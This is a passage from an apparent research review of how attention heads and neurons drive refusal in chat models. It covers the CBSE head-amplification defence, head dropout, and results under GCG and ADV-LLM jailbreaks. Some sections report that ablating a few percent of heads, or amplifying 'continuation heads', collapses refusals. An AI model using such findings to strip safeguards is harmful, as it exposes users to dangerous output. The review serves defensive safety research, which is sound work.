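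| Model | Safe under GCG, intact | 1% ablated | 3% ablated | 5% ablated | Neutral output put into harmful run | Harmful output put into neutral run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 54% | 40% | 32% | 16% | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 51% | 14% | 3% | 0% | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 3% | 9% | 2% | 0% | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 7% | 1% | 0% | 31.3% | 51.5% |
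| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 19% | 12% | 9% | 19.5% | 59.8% |

Safety drops steeply in every model that was fairly safe to begin with. LLaMA-3 lost nearly all of its safety at 1%, while LLaMA-2, the model in which Zhou and colleagues found their single powerful head, declined the most gradually. Guanaco's rise from 3% to 9% is probably noise.

These figures don't isolate the heads, because Chu and colleagues removed neurons at the same time. They also ran no random control for the ablation under GCG, though they did run one for a different measurement, how much the refusal heads write along the refusal direction. Removing the detection heads cut this amount sharply, removing the safety neurons cut it further, and removing random components, averaged over ten draws, barely changed it. This makes general damage a less likely explanation for the collapse under GCG but doesn't rule it out. Llama Guard,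 which is strict with answers from modified models, may also have counted some broken answers as unsafe.

LLaMA-3 is the exception in the table. Its safety collapsed fastest under ablation, yet swapping the detection heads' output hardly affected its refusal heads. The collapse therefore probably came mostly from losing the refusal heads or the neurons, not the detection heads. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) also suggests that a few heads strongly influence refusal in Llama-3-8B. It reports that adding a vector that opposes refusal at just eight selected heads, fewer than 2% of those analysed, raised the attack success rate from 0% to over 95%. Doing the same at random heads, a control that several of the ablation studies lack, had little effect. But an added vector can override a refusal signal that comes from elsewhere, so the eight heads may be a good place to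 intervene without being the source of the refusal.

The masks that Yu and colleagues trained also suggest that attention heads are only partly responsible for refusals, since removing 91 heads alone reduced refusals less than removing 31 heads along with some neurons.

Measuring the heads' outputs directly, without ablation, also indicates that most contribute little. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) projected the output of every head in three fine-tuned models onto directions for two kinds of refusal, those made because the model doesn't know the answer and those made because the request is unsafe. Most heads scored close to zero on both. However, the refusal signal was more spread out in the Gemma model. Ablating the heads selected for knowledge refusals raised the signal for refusing unsafe requests.

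### Removing heads and finding nothing

Other ablation experiments found no important heads. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes zeroing each of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers of 12 heads) in turn, throughout the answer. None of these ablations reduced the refusal rate. Broken ablation code could have produced the same result, so the researchers checked that the code worked. They also removed whole attention layers. Removing layer 12 left refusal intact, while removing layer 0 broke the model.

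The researchers repeated the layer test on Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model with heavier safety training. Of its 40 attention layers, only the first substantially reduced refusals when removed, from 100% to 69% of the 16 test requests. That layer does general early processing, and removing it also made the answers less coherent. They conclude that no single head or attention layer is necessary for refusal in the models they tested. They did not ablate MLPs or test models above 70 billion parameters.

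Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, zeroed up to 20 heads in each of three models. This changed at most one refusal per model, out of 39, 49 and 50. However, they had ranked the heads by attention to the system prompt, which may not identify the heads that respond to harm.

Self-repair may explain some of these null results. When a head is removed, later components can change their output and make up part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token. If removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. A head can therefore contribute a good deal to refusal even if removing it has little effect.

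The studies may disagree largely because they removed different numbers of heads and used different methods to remove them. The null results come from zeroing or shrinking the output of 20 heads or fewer. The large effects come from flattening attention, pushing a head's output the other way, or zeroing a few tens of heads, often with neurons as well. This explanation fits the numbers, but the studies also used different models, rankings and judges. A cleaner test would use one model, one ranking of heads and one judge, and vary only the type of ablation and the number of heads.

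The ablations also help explain why studies of Llama-2 list heads in different layers. If the early heads that Zhou and colleagues found and the later heads that Huang and colleagues found did the same job independently, the model would still refuse after losing either group. Removing either group greatly weakens refusals, which supports the idea that the later heads depend on the early ones. This argument would be stronger if both studies had used the same kind of ablation.

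### Necessary is not the same as sufficient

A component is necessary for a refusal if the refusal fails without it, and sufficient if supplying its output is enough to produce one. Ablation tests necessity, while patching can test either. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that putting output from a corrupted run into a normal one tests necessity, and putting normal output into a corrupted run tests sufficiency.

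In one of the guide's examples, three components are necessary for a model to complete a fact about the Nobel Peace Prize. Restoring only the last one in the chain, a single neuron, is enough to recover the right answer. Restoring either of the two earlier components alone is not enough.

Chu and colleagues test whether the detection heads are necessary by patching their output from a neutral run into a harmful one, and whether they are sufficient by doing the reverse. In all six models, the sufficiency figure is larger, sometimes by a wide margin (65.5% against 30.3% in LLaMA-2). One would expect this pattern if other components also send a harm signal to the refusal heads, because removing the detection heads' signal leaves the others in place, while adding it to a neutral run supplies a signal that was missing.

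*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that ablation and patching can disagree completely, at least in a simplified one-block model. The effect of ablating a component depends on how strongly it responds to the prompt, while the effect of patching it depends on how much its response differs between the two prompts, and neither quantity limits the other.

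To see how this affects amplification, suppose a model refuses whenever its total refusal signal exceeds 0.3, and two heads supply all of that signal.

| Invented case | Head A | Head B | Total | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Harmful prompt, A ablated | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Harmless prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Harmless prompt, A's output from the harmful run | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | Yes |
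| Jailbroken prompt | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | No |
| Jailbroken prompt, A doubled | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.36 | Yes |

The model still refuses without head A, so A is not necessary for refusal, but doubling A is sufficient to defeat the jailbreak. Someone who relied on single-head ablation would leave A off the list of safety-critical heads.

Ablation can also overstate the effect of amplifying a head. Suppose instead that head A only directs head B to the harmful word, and B writes the whole refusal signal. Ablating A would end the refusals, but if B already gives the harmful word nearly all its attention, doubling A would add almost nothing.

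### Why ablation says little about amplification

If a model's refusal signal $s$ responded linearly to the scaling factor $\alpha$ of a head, ablation would predict amplification exactly:

$$s(\alpha) = s(1) + (\alpha - 1)\,c$$

where $c$ is the head's contribution. Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes $c$ and setting $\alpha = 2$ adds it, so doubling a head would help exactly as much as deleting it hurts. Reading the ablation results as evidence for amplification assumes something like this.

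Real models are not linear, because of normalisation, softmax attention and self-repair. The ablation studies are also a poor match for the situation a defender faces. Most of them use plain harmful prompts, which an aligned model already refuses almost every time, so amplification has almost nothing to improve. Amplification has to work on jailbroken prompts, where a head that is essential on plain prompts may write very little to the residual stream. Chu and colleagues' ablation under GCG is more relevant because it starts from a model that an attack has already weakened, but it only removes components and does not amplify them.

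Ablation can also reveal heads that work against refusal, which a defender should not amplify. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies such heads in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Ablating 3% of these heads brought the share of harmful outputs below 10%.

Ablation is therefore most useful for narrowing the search. If removing a set of components breaks refusal, and removing random sets of the same size does not, the set probably contains components that the refusals depend on. Only scaling experiments can show whether multiplying their outputs helps.

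### Safety without safety-trained attention

Safety training may have changed the attention heads very little. Zhou and colleagues replaced all the attention weights in the aligned Llama-2 chat model with those of the base model, which had no safety training, and left everything else, including the MLPs, unchanged. The hybrid was nearly as safe as the aligned model, but flattening a single important head in the aligned model made it much less safe.

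The simplest explanation is that pre-training gave the heads the ability to detect harmful content, and safety training mostly taught other parts of the model to act on what the heads detect. This would also explain why the important heads of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B overlap, since the two share a base model, and it fits the large role that Chu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues found for neurons.

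Other explanations are possible. Fine-tuning may have changed the attention weights so little that swapping them back had little effect, or the aligned MLPs may be able to produce refusals from almost any reasonable input. The reverse experiment, putting the aligned attention weights into the base model, would help separate these possibilities, but Zhou and colleagues do not report it.

If the simplest explanation is right, amplifying early heads like 2.26 strengthens a general-purpose signal about the prompt. Any gain in safety then depends on how the later, safety-trained components respond to the stronger signal. Other abilities may also depend on the same heads.

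### Training refusal into more heads

Huang and colleagues regard concentration as a weakness, since an attacker needs to get around only a few heads, and they try to train it away. Their method, attention head dropout, randomly switches off heads while the model trains. The output $o_h$ of each head becomes

$$\tilde{o}_h = \frac{m_h}{1-\beta}\,o_h$$

where $m_h$ is 0 with probability $\beta$ and 1 otherwise. They set $\beta$ to 0.5 for harmful requests, so on average half the heads in every layer are off and the rest have their outputs doubled, which keeps the expected total the same. For harmless requests, they switch off nothing.

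The training data contain 256 harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, with the model's own answers as targets. This trains the model to give its usual refusals with half its heads missing. The harmful examples get a weight of 0.2 in the training objective and the harmless ones 0.8, to protect the model's other abilities. Huang and colleagues apply dropout in every layer, not just the layers where they found important heads, to avoid tying the method to one model.

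When the ablation test was repeated on the trained models, harmful answers increased much more slowly as heads were removed. The models also resisted attacks far better. The table shows each model before and after training. SI-GCG is a variant of GCG, and the over-refusal figures come from the OR-Bench-Hard-1K benchmark.

| Model | Harmful answers under SI-GCG | Harmful answers under AutoDAN | MMLU score | Over-refusal |
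|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 80% → 0% | 71% → 0% | 46.4 → 45.6 | 79.1% → 81.1% |
| Llama-3 | 74% → 0% | 100% → 1.3% | 65.0 → 63.8 | 62.6% → 60.2% |
| Qwen | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 54.2 → 53.2 | 54.3% → 54.2% |
| Qwen-2 | 75% → 8% | 100% → 21% | 69.9 → 70.0 | 14.5% → 13.3% |

The gains are large and the drawbacks small, though Qwen-2 remains fairly vulnerable to AutoDAN. It is less clear whether spreading refusal over more heads caused the gains. The models received extra training on refusals as well as dropout, and Huang and colleagues do not report results for the same training without dropout. They note only that lower dropout rates, 0.1 and 0.3, can lead to overfitting and a notable loss of general ability.

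Dropout also takes more compute than amplification, since it needs ten passes over the training data instead of a change of scaling factor. The two methods may not combine well, because in a model that spreads refusal over many heads, the top 3% would presumably account for less of the refusal signal, so doubling them would add less.

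## What happens when safety heads are scaled up by a fixed factor?

Doubling the output of a few dozen safety heads makes small chat models much harder to jailbreak, at least with attacks built for the original model. It also reduces general ability and increases over-refusal. Doubling is close to the largest useful factor, because at factors of 3 or 4 the safety rate usually collapses, often to well below where it started.

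Nearly all of this evidence comes from one research group, which published a workshop paper in 2025 and a longer study in 2026. Results from a second group, which amplified one to three heads, provide a partial check.

### From DRefA to CBSE

In the 2025 workshop paper *How to Make LLMs Safer?*, Chu, Sun and Weng scaled up harmful detection heads and refusal heads together and called the result the Detection–Refusal Advanced LLM (DRefA). LLaMA-3's safety rate, as judged by Llama Guard, rose from 77% to 99% under the GCG attack and from 15% to 99% under the ADV-LLM attack.

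In 2026, Chu and colleagues extended the work to six models, added the ablation and patching tests, and included safety neurons as a third kind of component. They call their method for writing the scaling permanently into the weights Circuit-Based Safety Editing (CBSE). CBSE scales only heads in some models and both heads and neurons in others, so several of its results don't isolate the effect of scaling heads.

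The main experiment does isolate them. It covers LLaMA-3-8B, LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Guanaco-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, all in versions tuned to follow instructions, and it works like this:

1. Rank every head by its detection score and, separately, by its refusal alignment coefficient. Take the top 3% of each list, which is about 31 heads per list in a model with 1,024.
2. Multiply the output of the chosen heads by 2.
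3. Give the model harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, in three forms: plain, with a GCG suffix, and with an ADV-LLM suffix. GCG gets 1,000 optimisation steps to find a separate suffix for each request.
4. Have Llama Guard classify the answers.

The suffixes come from attacks on the unmodified models. The table gives the share of safe answers for plain requests, then GCG, then ADV-LLM.

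| Model | Unmodified | Detection heads × 2 | Refusal heads × 2 | Both × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 100 / 72 / 14 | 100 / 97 / 37 | 100 / 92 / 54 | 100 / 99 / 89 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 100 / 55 / 10 | 100 / 68 / 79 | 100 / 75 / 57 | 100 / 87 / 92 |
| Mistral-7B | 99 / 40 / 9 | 99 / 79 / 26 | 100 / 65 / 16 | 100 / 86 / 48 |
| Guanaco-7B | 64 / 6 / 10 | 73 / 8 / 17 | 76 / 18 / 26 | 85 / 30 / 41 |
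| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 / 27 / 3 | 100 / 52 / 4 | 100 / 46 / 4 | 100 / 56 / 12 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100 / 53 / 8 | 100 / 91 / 50 | 100 / 88 / 15 | 100 / 93 / 19 |

Doubling both kinds of head made every model safer under both attacks. The average rate of safe responses across the six models rose from 42% to 75% under GCG and from 9% to 50% under ADV-LLM. Plain requests left little room for improvement, since every model except Guanaco already answered them safely at least 99% of the time.

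The gains vary a lot between models. After scaling, the two LLaMA models resisted around 90% of ADV-LLM attacks, while Qwen2.5 resisted 12%. Guanaco improved but remained easy to jailbreak. It was the least safe model to begin with, and amplification can only strengthen a refusal signal that the model already produces.

These results also qualify Zhou and colleagues' 2024 conclusion that scaling a safety head's output changes the model's behaviour little. They scaled the output towards zero in at most a few heads, whereas doubling the output of about sixty heads clearly changes behaviour.

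### Do the two kinds of head help each other?

In LLaMA-3 under ADV-LLM, doubling the detection heads raised the safety rate by 23 points, doubling the refusal heads raised it by 40, and doubling both raised it by 75, which is more than the sum. The safety rate may rise steeply once the total refusal signal passes some level. Another possible explanation is that the refusal heads act on a signal from the detection heads, so doubling both can multiply the signal by up to four. But this fits LLaMA-3 poorly, because patching its detection heads barely affected its refusal heads.

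In Qwen3, doubling both the detection heads and the refusal heads worked less well than doubling the detection heads alone. Under ADV-LLM, the model scored 50% with only the detection heads doubled and 19% with both doubled. The same thing happened on a second collection of harmful requests, MaliciousInstruct. There, Qwen3 scored 62% under ADV-LLM with no edit, 82% with the detection heads doubled, and 53% with both doubled, so the full head edit left it less safe than no edit. The other five models improved on that collection, and the six-model average rose from 55% to 75%.

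Chu and colleagues describe the combined results as the strongest and most consistent. That is true of the averages, but a defender with one particular model would still have to try each combination on it.

### How reliable are the gains?

To check that the results were not due to chance, Chu and colleagues repeated the GCG test on the final CBSE models with five random seeds for generating the answers, using 100 prompts per seed. If they kept the best combination from the main experiment for each model, as they describe, only LLaMA-3's edit consists of heads alone.

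| Model | Unmodified, % safe | CBSE, % safe |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 80.2 ± 2.8 | 99.4 ± 0.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 55.8 ± 1.8 | 95.4 ± 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8 ± 4.8 | 95.0 ± 0.6 |
| Guanaco-7B | 13.0 ± 2.7 | 53.8 ± 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 ± 3.2 | 93.4 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.6 ± 2.7 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |

The gains are far larger than the variation between seeds. As in the main experiment, they were measured using attacks generated against the undefended models. The rise from 43.2% to 69.7% in the paper's abstract is smaller because it corresponds to a harder test, in which the researchers regenerated the suffixes against the edited models.

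The baselines differ across the paper. Unmodified LLaMA-3 scores 72% under GCG in the main experiment, 75% in the ablation test, 77% in the test with regenerated suffixes, and 81% and 84% in two comparisons with other defences. Unmodified Mistral ranges from 36% to 51%. Chu and colleagues attribute small discrepancies like these to variation between seeds, but that can't explain all of them, because 72% and 84% are more than four standard deviations apart. Scores for the edited models vary too. Mistral with heads and neurons scaled scores 87% in the main experiment and 95.0% in the seed test, where the standard deviation is 0.6. The runs presumably differed in something besides the seed, perhaps the choice of prompts. A gain of forty points is much larger than these discrepancies, but a difference of five points between two methods means very little unless both come from the same run.

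The results could also depend on the judge, but a human check of 100 answers eases this concern. The annotator did not know which model had written each answer or whether that model had been edited. The safety rate rose from 68% for the unmodified models to 94% for the edited ones in the human's ratings, from 70% to 96% in Claude's, and from 63% to 78% in Llama Guard's. Most of the paper's numbers come from Llama Guard, and its ratings show the smallest gain.

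The human-rated figure probably overstates the edit's benefit, because incoherent answers counted as safe. The sample is also small and easier than usual. Llama Guard rated 63% of the unmodified models' answers safe on this sample, compared with an average of 46.5% in the seed test.

String matching suggests that some of the "safe" answers are not refusals. With both kinds of head doubled, Llama Guard rates 30% of Guanaco's answers under GCG as safe, but only 7% contain a stock refusal phrase. On plain harmful requests, amplification raises Guanaco's safe rate from 64% to 85% by Llama Guard's ratings, while the share of answers with a stock phrase falls from 57% to 48%. The amplified Guanaco may be giving off-topic or vague, harmless answers. For the two LLaMA models and Mistral, the two measures agree closely.

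Chu and colleagues include random controls in their ablation experiments, but they don't report what happens when 3% of heads, chosen at random, are doubled. Some of the gain from amplification might therefore come from disturbing the model in any way, since a GCG suffix is tuned to one set of weights and may stop working when they change. An experiment by Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, makes this less likely. They steered two models with amplified heads and repeated the procedure with random heads. The chosen heads cut the attack success rate on MaliciousInstruct from 58% to 10% in LLaMA-2 and from 68% to 7% in Qwen2.5, while the random heads cut it only to 53% and 67%. Their jailbreak relies on fixed wording, though, so the result doesn't settle the question for optimised suffixes.

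### Comparison with other defences

Chu and colleagues compared CBSE with two defences that need no training. SmoothLLM combines the model's responses to several randomly altered copies of the prompt, on the theory that changing some characters in an adversarial suffix breaks it. Activation steering adds a fixed vector, here the refusal direction, to the residual stream. Each figure is the share of safe answers to 100 GCG prompts.

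| Defence | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-4B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 45 | 59 | 62 |
| Activation steering | 82 | 70 | 96 | 83 |
| SmoothLLM | 100 | 92 | 99 | 97 |
| CBSE | 98 | 95 | 100 | 98 |

CBSE and SmoothLLM are effectively tied, but SmoothLLM queried the model on six copies of every prompt, so it needs about six times the computation, while an edited model runs at its original speed. Chu and colleagues also argue that altering the prompt damages ordinary performance, citing a fall from 76.7% to 70.3% for LLaMA-2 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, in SmoothLLM's original evaluation. This argument is weakened by the slightly larger loss their own edit causes on the same test, where Qwen2.5's score falls from 79.2% to 71.6%.

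The comparison with steering is more relevant to amplification because it tests multiplying activations against adding a vector to them. Multiplying did better by 15 points on average, and in LLaMA-3 adding the vector had almost no effect. However, the effect of steering depends on the length of the vector and where in the model it is added, and the paper reports neither. A longer vector might have worked better but also caused more over-refusal. The comparison needs safety and over-refusal results for both methods at several strengths, but it includes only one strength of steering and no over-refusal results for it. CBSE also had an advantage in Mistral and Qwen3, where it scaled neurons as well as heads.

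The other two comparisons are with defences that retrain the model:

- Latent adversarial training, which trains the model to withstand disturbances to its internal activations, reached 100% on LLaMA-3, against 99% for CBSE and 84% for the unmodified model.
- Circuit breakers, which fine-tunes a model so that harmful content disrupts its internal state, raised Mistral from 44% to 74%, compared with 87% for CBSE. It lowered LLaMA-3 from 84% to 65%, compared with 99% for CBSE.

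It is odd that circuit breakers, a defence, left the model less safe. Chu and colleagues conclude that the method degrades on this set of prompts, but their judge, Llama Guard, may also be responsible. Circuit breakers is meant to make a model produce broken text when it starts to write something harmful. If Llama Guard counts broken text as unsafe, it would mark the method down for working as intended. Llama Guard also rated more answers from edited models unsafe than the human annotator did. A human check on the circuit breakers answers would have helped, but the 100 answers that the annotator read came only from the original and CBSE models.

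### Too much amplification

Chu and colleagues tested every combination of factors 2, 3 and 4 for the detection heads and 2, 3 and 4 for the refusal heads, on the top 1%, 3% and 5% of each list. This gave 27 settings for each model, none of which scaled neurons. The table gives the GCG results for the settings where both factors are the same. The unmodified rates come from the main experiment.

| Model | Unmodified | Top 1%: × 2, × 3, × 4 | Top 3%: × 2, × 3, × 4 | Top 5%: × 2, × 3, × 4 |
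|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 72 | 91, 94, 28 | 99, 86, 8 | 99, 53, 1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 55 | 89, 88, 5 | 85, 5, 6 | 87, 7, 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 59, 65, 47 | 84, 68, 8 | 89, 17, 7 |
| Guanaco-7B | 6 | 7, 10, 25 | 28, 59, 6 | 50, 48, 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 33, 45, 42 | 54, 8, 2 | 57, 3, 3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53 | 90, 92, 99 | 94, 9, 2 | 93, 4, 10 |

With the top 3% of heads amplified, LLaMA-2's safety rate falls from 85% at a factor of 2 to 5% at a factor of 3. LLaMA-3's is still 86% at a factor of 3 but drops to 8% at 4. At a factor of 4, no model is safer than it was without amplification, and the average safety rate is about 5%. Results for ADV-LLM are similar, except that Mistral's safety rate is still 33% at a factor of 4.

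Guanaco's best result in the table is 59%, at a factor of 3, where LLaMA-2 and both Qwen models have already collapsed. A model with a weak refusal signal may need a larger factor.

Scaling fewer heads by a larger factor can give a different safety rate from scaling more heads by a smaller factor, even when the total number of added copies is the same. Quadrupling the top 1% of heads adds three copies of each head's output, while doubling the top 3% adds one copy for each of three times as many heads. In LLaMA-2, the safety rate is 5% with the first setting and 85% with the second. In Qwen3, the rates are 99% and 94%, respectively.

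Models also differ in which kind of head makes them less safe when amplified too strongly. With the top 3% of heads amplified, LLaMA-2 keeps a safety rate of 91% when the detection heads are scaled by 3 and the refusal heads by 2, but only 53% when the factors are swapped. In Qwen3 the reverse holds, with a safety rate of 59% when the detection heads are scaled by 3 and 94% when the refusal heads are.

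Only 5 of the 27 settings beat the main experiment's baselines for all six models under both attacks. Chu and colleagues measured MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, for three of those five settings. The table shows the figures for these three settings, averaged over the six models.

| Setting | Safe under GCG | Safe under ADV-LLM | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 42% | 9% | 59.0% |
| Top 3%, both × 2 | 74% | 50% | 56.7% |
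| Top 3%, detection × 3, refusal × 2 | 70% | 59% | 48.6% |
| Top 5%, both × 2 | 79% | 64% | 51.6% |

Doubling the top 5% gives more safety than doubling the top 3%, but it triples the loss on MMLU, so 3% and a factor of 2 look sensible. However, the researchers chose these values after seeing results on the same two attacks they report, without a separate set of prompts for tuning.

The best number of heads to scale depends on the method for choosing the factors. Obidov and colleagues, who learn the factors and let them fall below 1, get their best results with 20% to 30% of all heads.

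### Why the safety rate collapses

Chu and colleagues do not explain the collapse, and they don't show what the over-amplified models write. What follows is conjecture.

The most likely explanation for the lost refusals is general damage to the model. Scaling only the detection heads by a factor of 3 lowered Qwen3's MMLU score from 72.6% to 43.5%. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%, and the drop removed about three-fifths of the score above guessing. There are no MMLU scores for the settings where both factors are 3 or 4.

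A rough calculation suggests how the damage might arise. It assumes that all 1,024 heads write vectors of equal length in unrelated directions, which is not true of real models. The chosen heads, about 62 of them, then supply 6% of the squared length of the heads' combined output. Doubling their output raises this share to 20%, tripling it to 37%, and quadrupling it to 51%. Because layer normalisation rescales the total, the other heads' contributions shrink in proportion. A signal that passes through two amplified heads in turn can also be scaled twice, by 4 in total when the factor is 2 and by 16 when it is 4.

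Damage alone doesn't explain why Llama Guard classifies the answers as harmful. Either the broken models actually comply with harmful requests, or they write nonsense that Llama Guard classifies as unsafe because the request was harmful. The human annotator was instructed to count incoherent text as safe, so a model that produced only gibberish would be rated 100% safe by the human and might be rated 5% safe by Llama Guard. Reading a few dozen answers would settle whether the models are complying or writing nonsense.

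### Scaling one to three heads much harder

Deng and colleagues amplified far fewer heads, by factors of up to 5. They tested LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a jailbreak in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer.

They first ranked all heads by path patching, a form of activation patching that swaps one head's output between a prompt the model refuses and a jailbroken version of it. Then they zeroed each of the ten highest-ranked heads in turn. They called a head a safety head if removing it raised the attack success rate, and a continuation head if removing it lowered the rate. Zeroing the heads shows the direction of their effect, which avoids a risk of unsigned scores, amplifying a head that works against refusal.

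The table gives the attack success rate in LLaMA-2 when they multiplied the output of one, two or three safety heads by 5.

| Harmful requests | Unmodified | 1 head | 2 heads | 3 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 11.7% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| JailbreakBench | 26% | 21% | 14% | 16% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58% | 41% | 25% | 16% |

Amplifying three safety heads out of 1,024 heads in total cut successful attacks by between two-fifths and three-quarters. Amplifying continuation heads made attacks more successful, and amplifying three of them raised the attack success rate on MaliciousInstruct from 58% to 92%. The gain from amplifying a single safety head levelled off above a factor of 4, and the attack success rate did not rise again.

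Deng and colleagues may have seen no collapse because three heads are too few to dominate the residual stream, even at a factor of 5. Their scoring could also have hidden a collapse. GPT-4, the judge, counted an attack as successful only if the answer gave meaningful help with the harmful request, so nonsense would count as a successful defence. The models also wrote only 32 tokens per answer, too few to show whether an answer that starts with a disclaimer then complies.

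A separate test shows that heavy amplification can distort a model even when the attack success rate is low. Deng and colleagues asked each model to say, with a single yes or no, whether a request was illegal or harmful. The table gives the share of harmful AdvBench requests that each model identified as harmful.

| Model | × 0 | × 1 | × 2 | × 3 | × 4 | × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 51.5% | 89.0% | 93.1% | 94.6% | 95.2% | 96.2% |
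| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% | 92.9% | 57.1% | 44.6% |

In LLaMA-2, the safety heads seem to help the model recognise harm. Removing them nearly halved recognition, while amplifying them improved it but raised false alarms on harmless requests from 0.2% to 2.0%. In Qwen2.5, removing the heads left recognition unchanged, and amplifying them by a factor of 5 more than halved it. Deng and colleagues infer that the Qwen2.5 heads control refusal itself, so the over-amplified model refuses even to answer the yes-or-no question used to test recognition. This kind of over-refusal is a plausible explanation, but a model too damaged to follow the instruction would produce the same results, and they don't report how many of the failed answers were refusals.

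On either reading, about 3 is the largest factor by which these few heads in Qwen2.5 can be scaled without side effects. Qwen2.5 collapsed earlier in the 3% experiments, between factors of 2 and 3, as one would expect when scaling many more heads.

### What amplification costs in general ability

Chu and colleagues tested the CBSE models on four multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, PIQA, HellaSwag (which asks for the sensible continuation of a scene) and WinoGrande (which asks what an ambiguous word refers to). They also measured how well the models predict ordinary writing, using perplexity on Wikipedia text. Lower perplexity is better, and a value of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next tokens.

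| Model | MMLU | PIQA | WinoGrande | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 66.6 → 63.1 | 80.9 → 79.7 | 76.2 → 75.6 | 10.05 → 10.85 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 47.6 → 43.9 | 76.3 → 75.1 | 72.5 → 67.6 | 11.62 → 18.35 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.1 → 55.8 | 82.2 → 80.5 | 78.7 → 76.6 | 9.90 → 10.90 |
| Guanaco-7B | 33.8 → 33.7 | 79.0 → 78.3 | 72.9 → 73.5 | 10.51 → 11.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0 → 71.3 | 79.2 → 71.6 | 74.9 → 69.5 | 9.41 → 13.00 |
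| Qwen3-4B | 72.6 → 69.2 | 77.9 → 76.3 | 66.5 → 66.1 | 13.07 → 15.94 |

HellaSwag scores fell by less than 1.4 points in every model. Chu and colleagues report an average loss of 1.7% over the four benchmarks, though their figures average about 2.0 points. MMLU scores fell most, by an average of 2.8 points.

Most of the MMLU loss comes from the heads. Doubling the safety heads alone lowers MMLU by 2.2 points on average, and by as much as 4.1 in Mistral. It isn't entirely clear which edit each row of results describes, because the MMLU figures for five models, including LLaMA-3, are identical to those the researchers report elsewhere for editing heads and neurons together. LLaMA-3, however, had its best safety results with heads alone.

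The perplexity increases are harder to dismiss. Chu and colleagues call them modest, which is true of the roughly 10% increases in LLaMA-3, Mistral and Guanaco. But perplexity rises by 38% in Qwen2.5 and 58% in LLaMA-2. Multiple-choice tests can miss this damage because the model only has to prefer the right option to three wrong ones, which it may still do when its running text has become noticeably worse. None of the benchmarks requires the edited model to write anything long.

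The four benchmarks also don't cover instruction-following. Deng and colleagues measured it with IFEval for a related method, which amplifies a model's safety heads and continuation heads separately by a factor of 3, then raises the probability of tokens favoured with the safety heads amplified and lowers the probability of those favoured with the continuation heads amplified. The IFEval score fell from 31.6% to 29.8% in LLaMA-2 and from 72.5% to 61.6% in Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5's MMLU score fell only 2.3 points, so MMLU alone would not have revealed the harm to instruction-following. Using random heads also lowered Qwen2.5's IFEval score by 7.4 points, so much of the damage came from the procedure rather than the particular heads. Whether CBSE does similar harm is unknown.

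### More refusals of harmless requests

Chu and colleagues measured over-refusal on 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests designed to look harmful, and counted refusals by matching keywords.

| Model | Unmodified | CBSE | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 38.8% | 45.3% | +6.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 69.4% | 64.2% | −5.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 48.3% | +16.7 |
| Guanaco-7B | 19.7% | 26.2% | +6.5 |
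| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8% | 28.0% | +9.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.1% | 35.9% | +9.8 |

After the edit, five of the six models refused harmless requests more often, each by more than the roughly four points that chance would rarely exceed with 1,000 prompts. Mistral refused 167 more out of 1,000, an increase of about half. The paper calls these changes marginal and suggests that the edit makes the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, instead of making it refuse more of everything. If that were so, refusals of harmless requests would have stayed level or fallen.

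Some increase in refusals is expected, because scaling the refusal heads by two also pushes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones towards refusal, though less strongly than harmful prompts. Such lookalikes are a small part of what most people ask a chat model, so this is a stress test. Chu and colleagues do not report refusal rates on everyday requests.

LLaMA-2's refusal heads distinguish harmful prompts from harmless prompts that resemble them less well than Qwen3's do, so over-refusal should have risen, but it fell. Keyword matching may explain this, because it counts a garbled answer with no stock refusal phrase as compliance. The edit worsened LLaMA-2's perplexity the most, and if some of its refusals turned into garbled text, the measured over-refusal rate would fall without the answers becoming more helpful.

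## Can the choice of heads and factors be learned?

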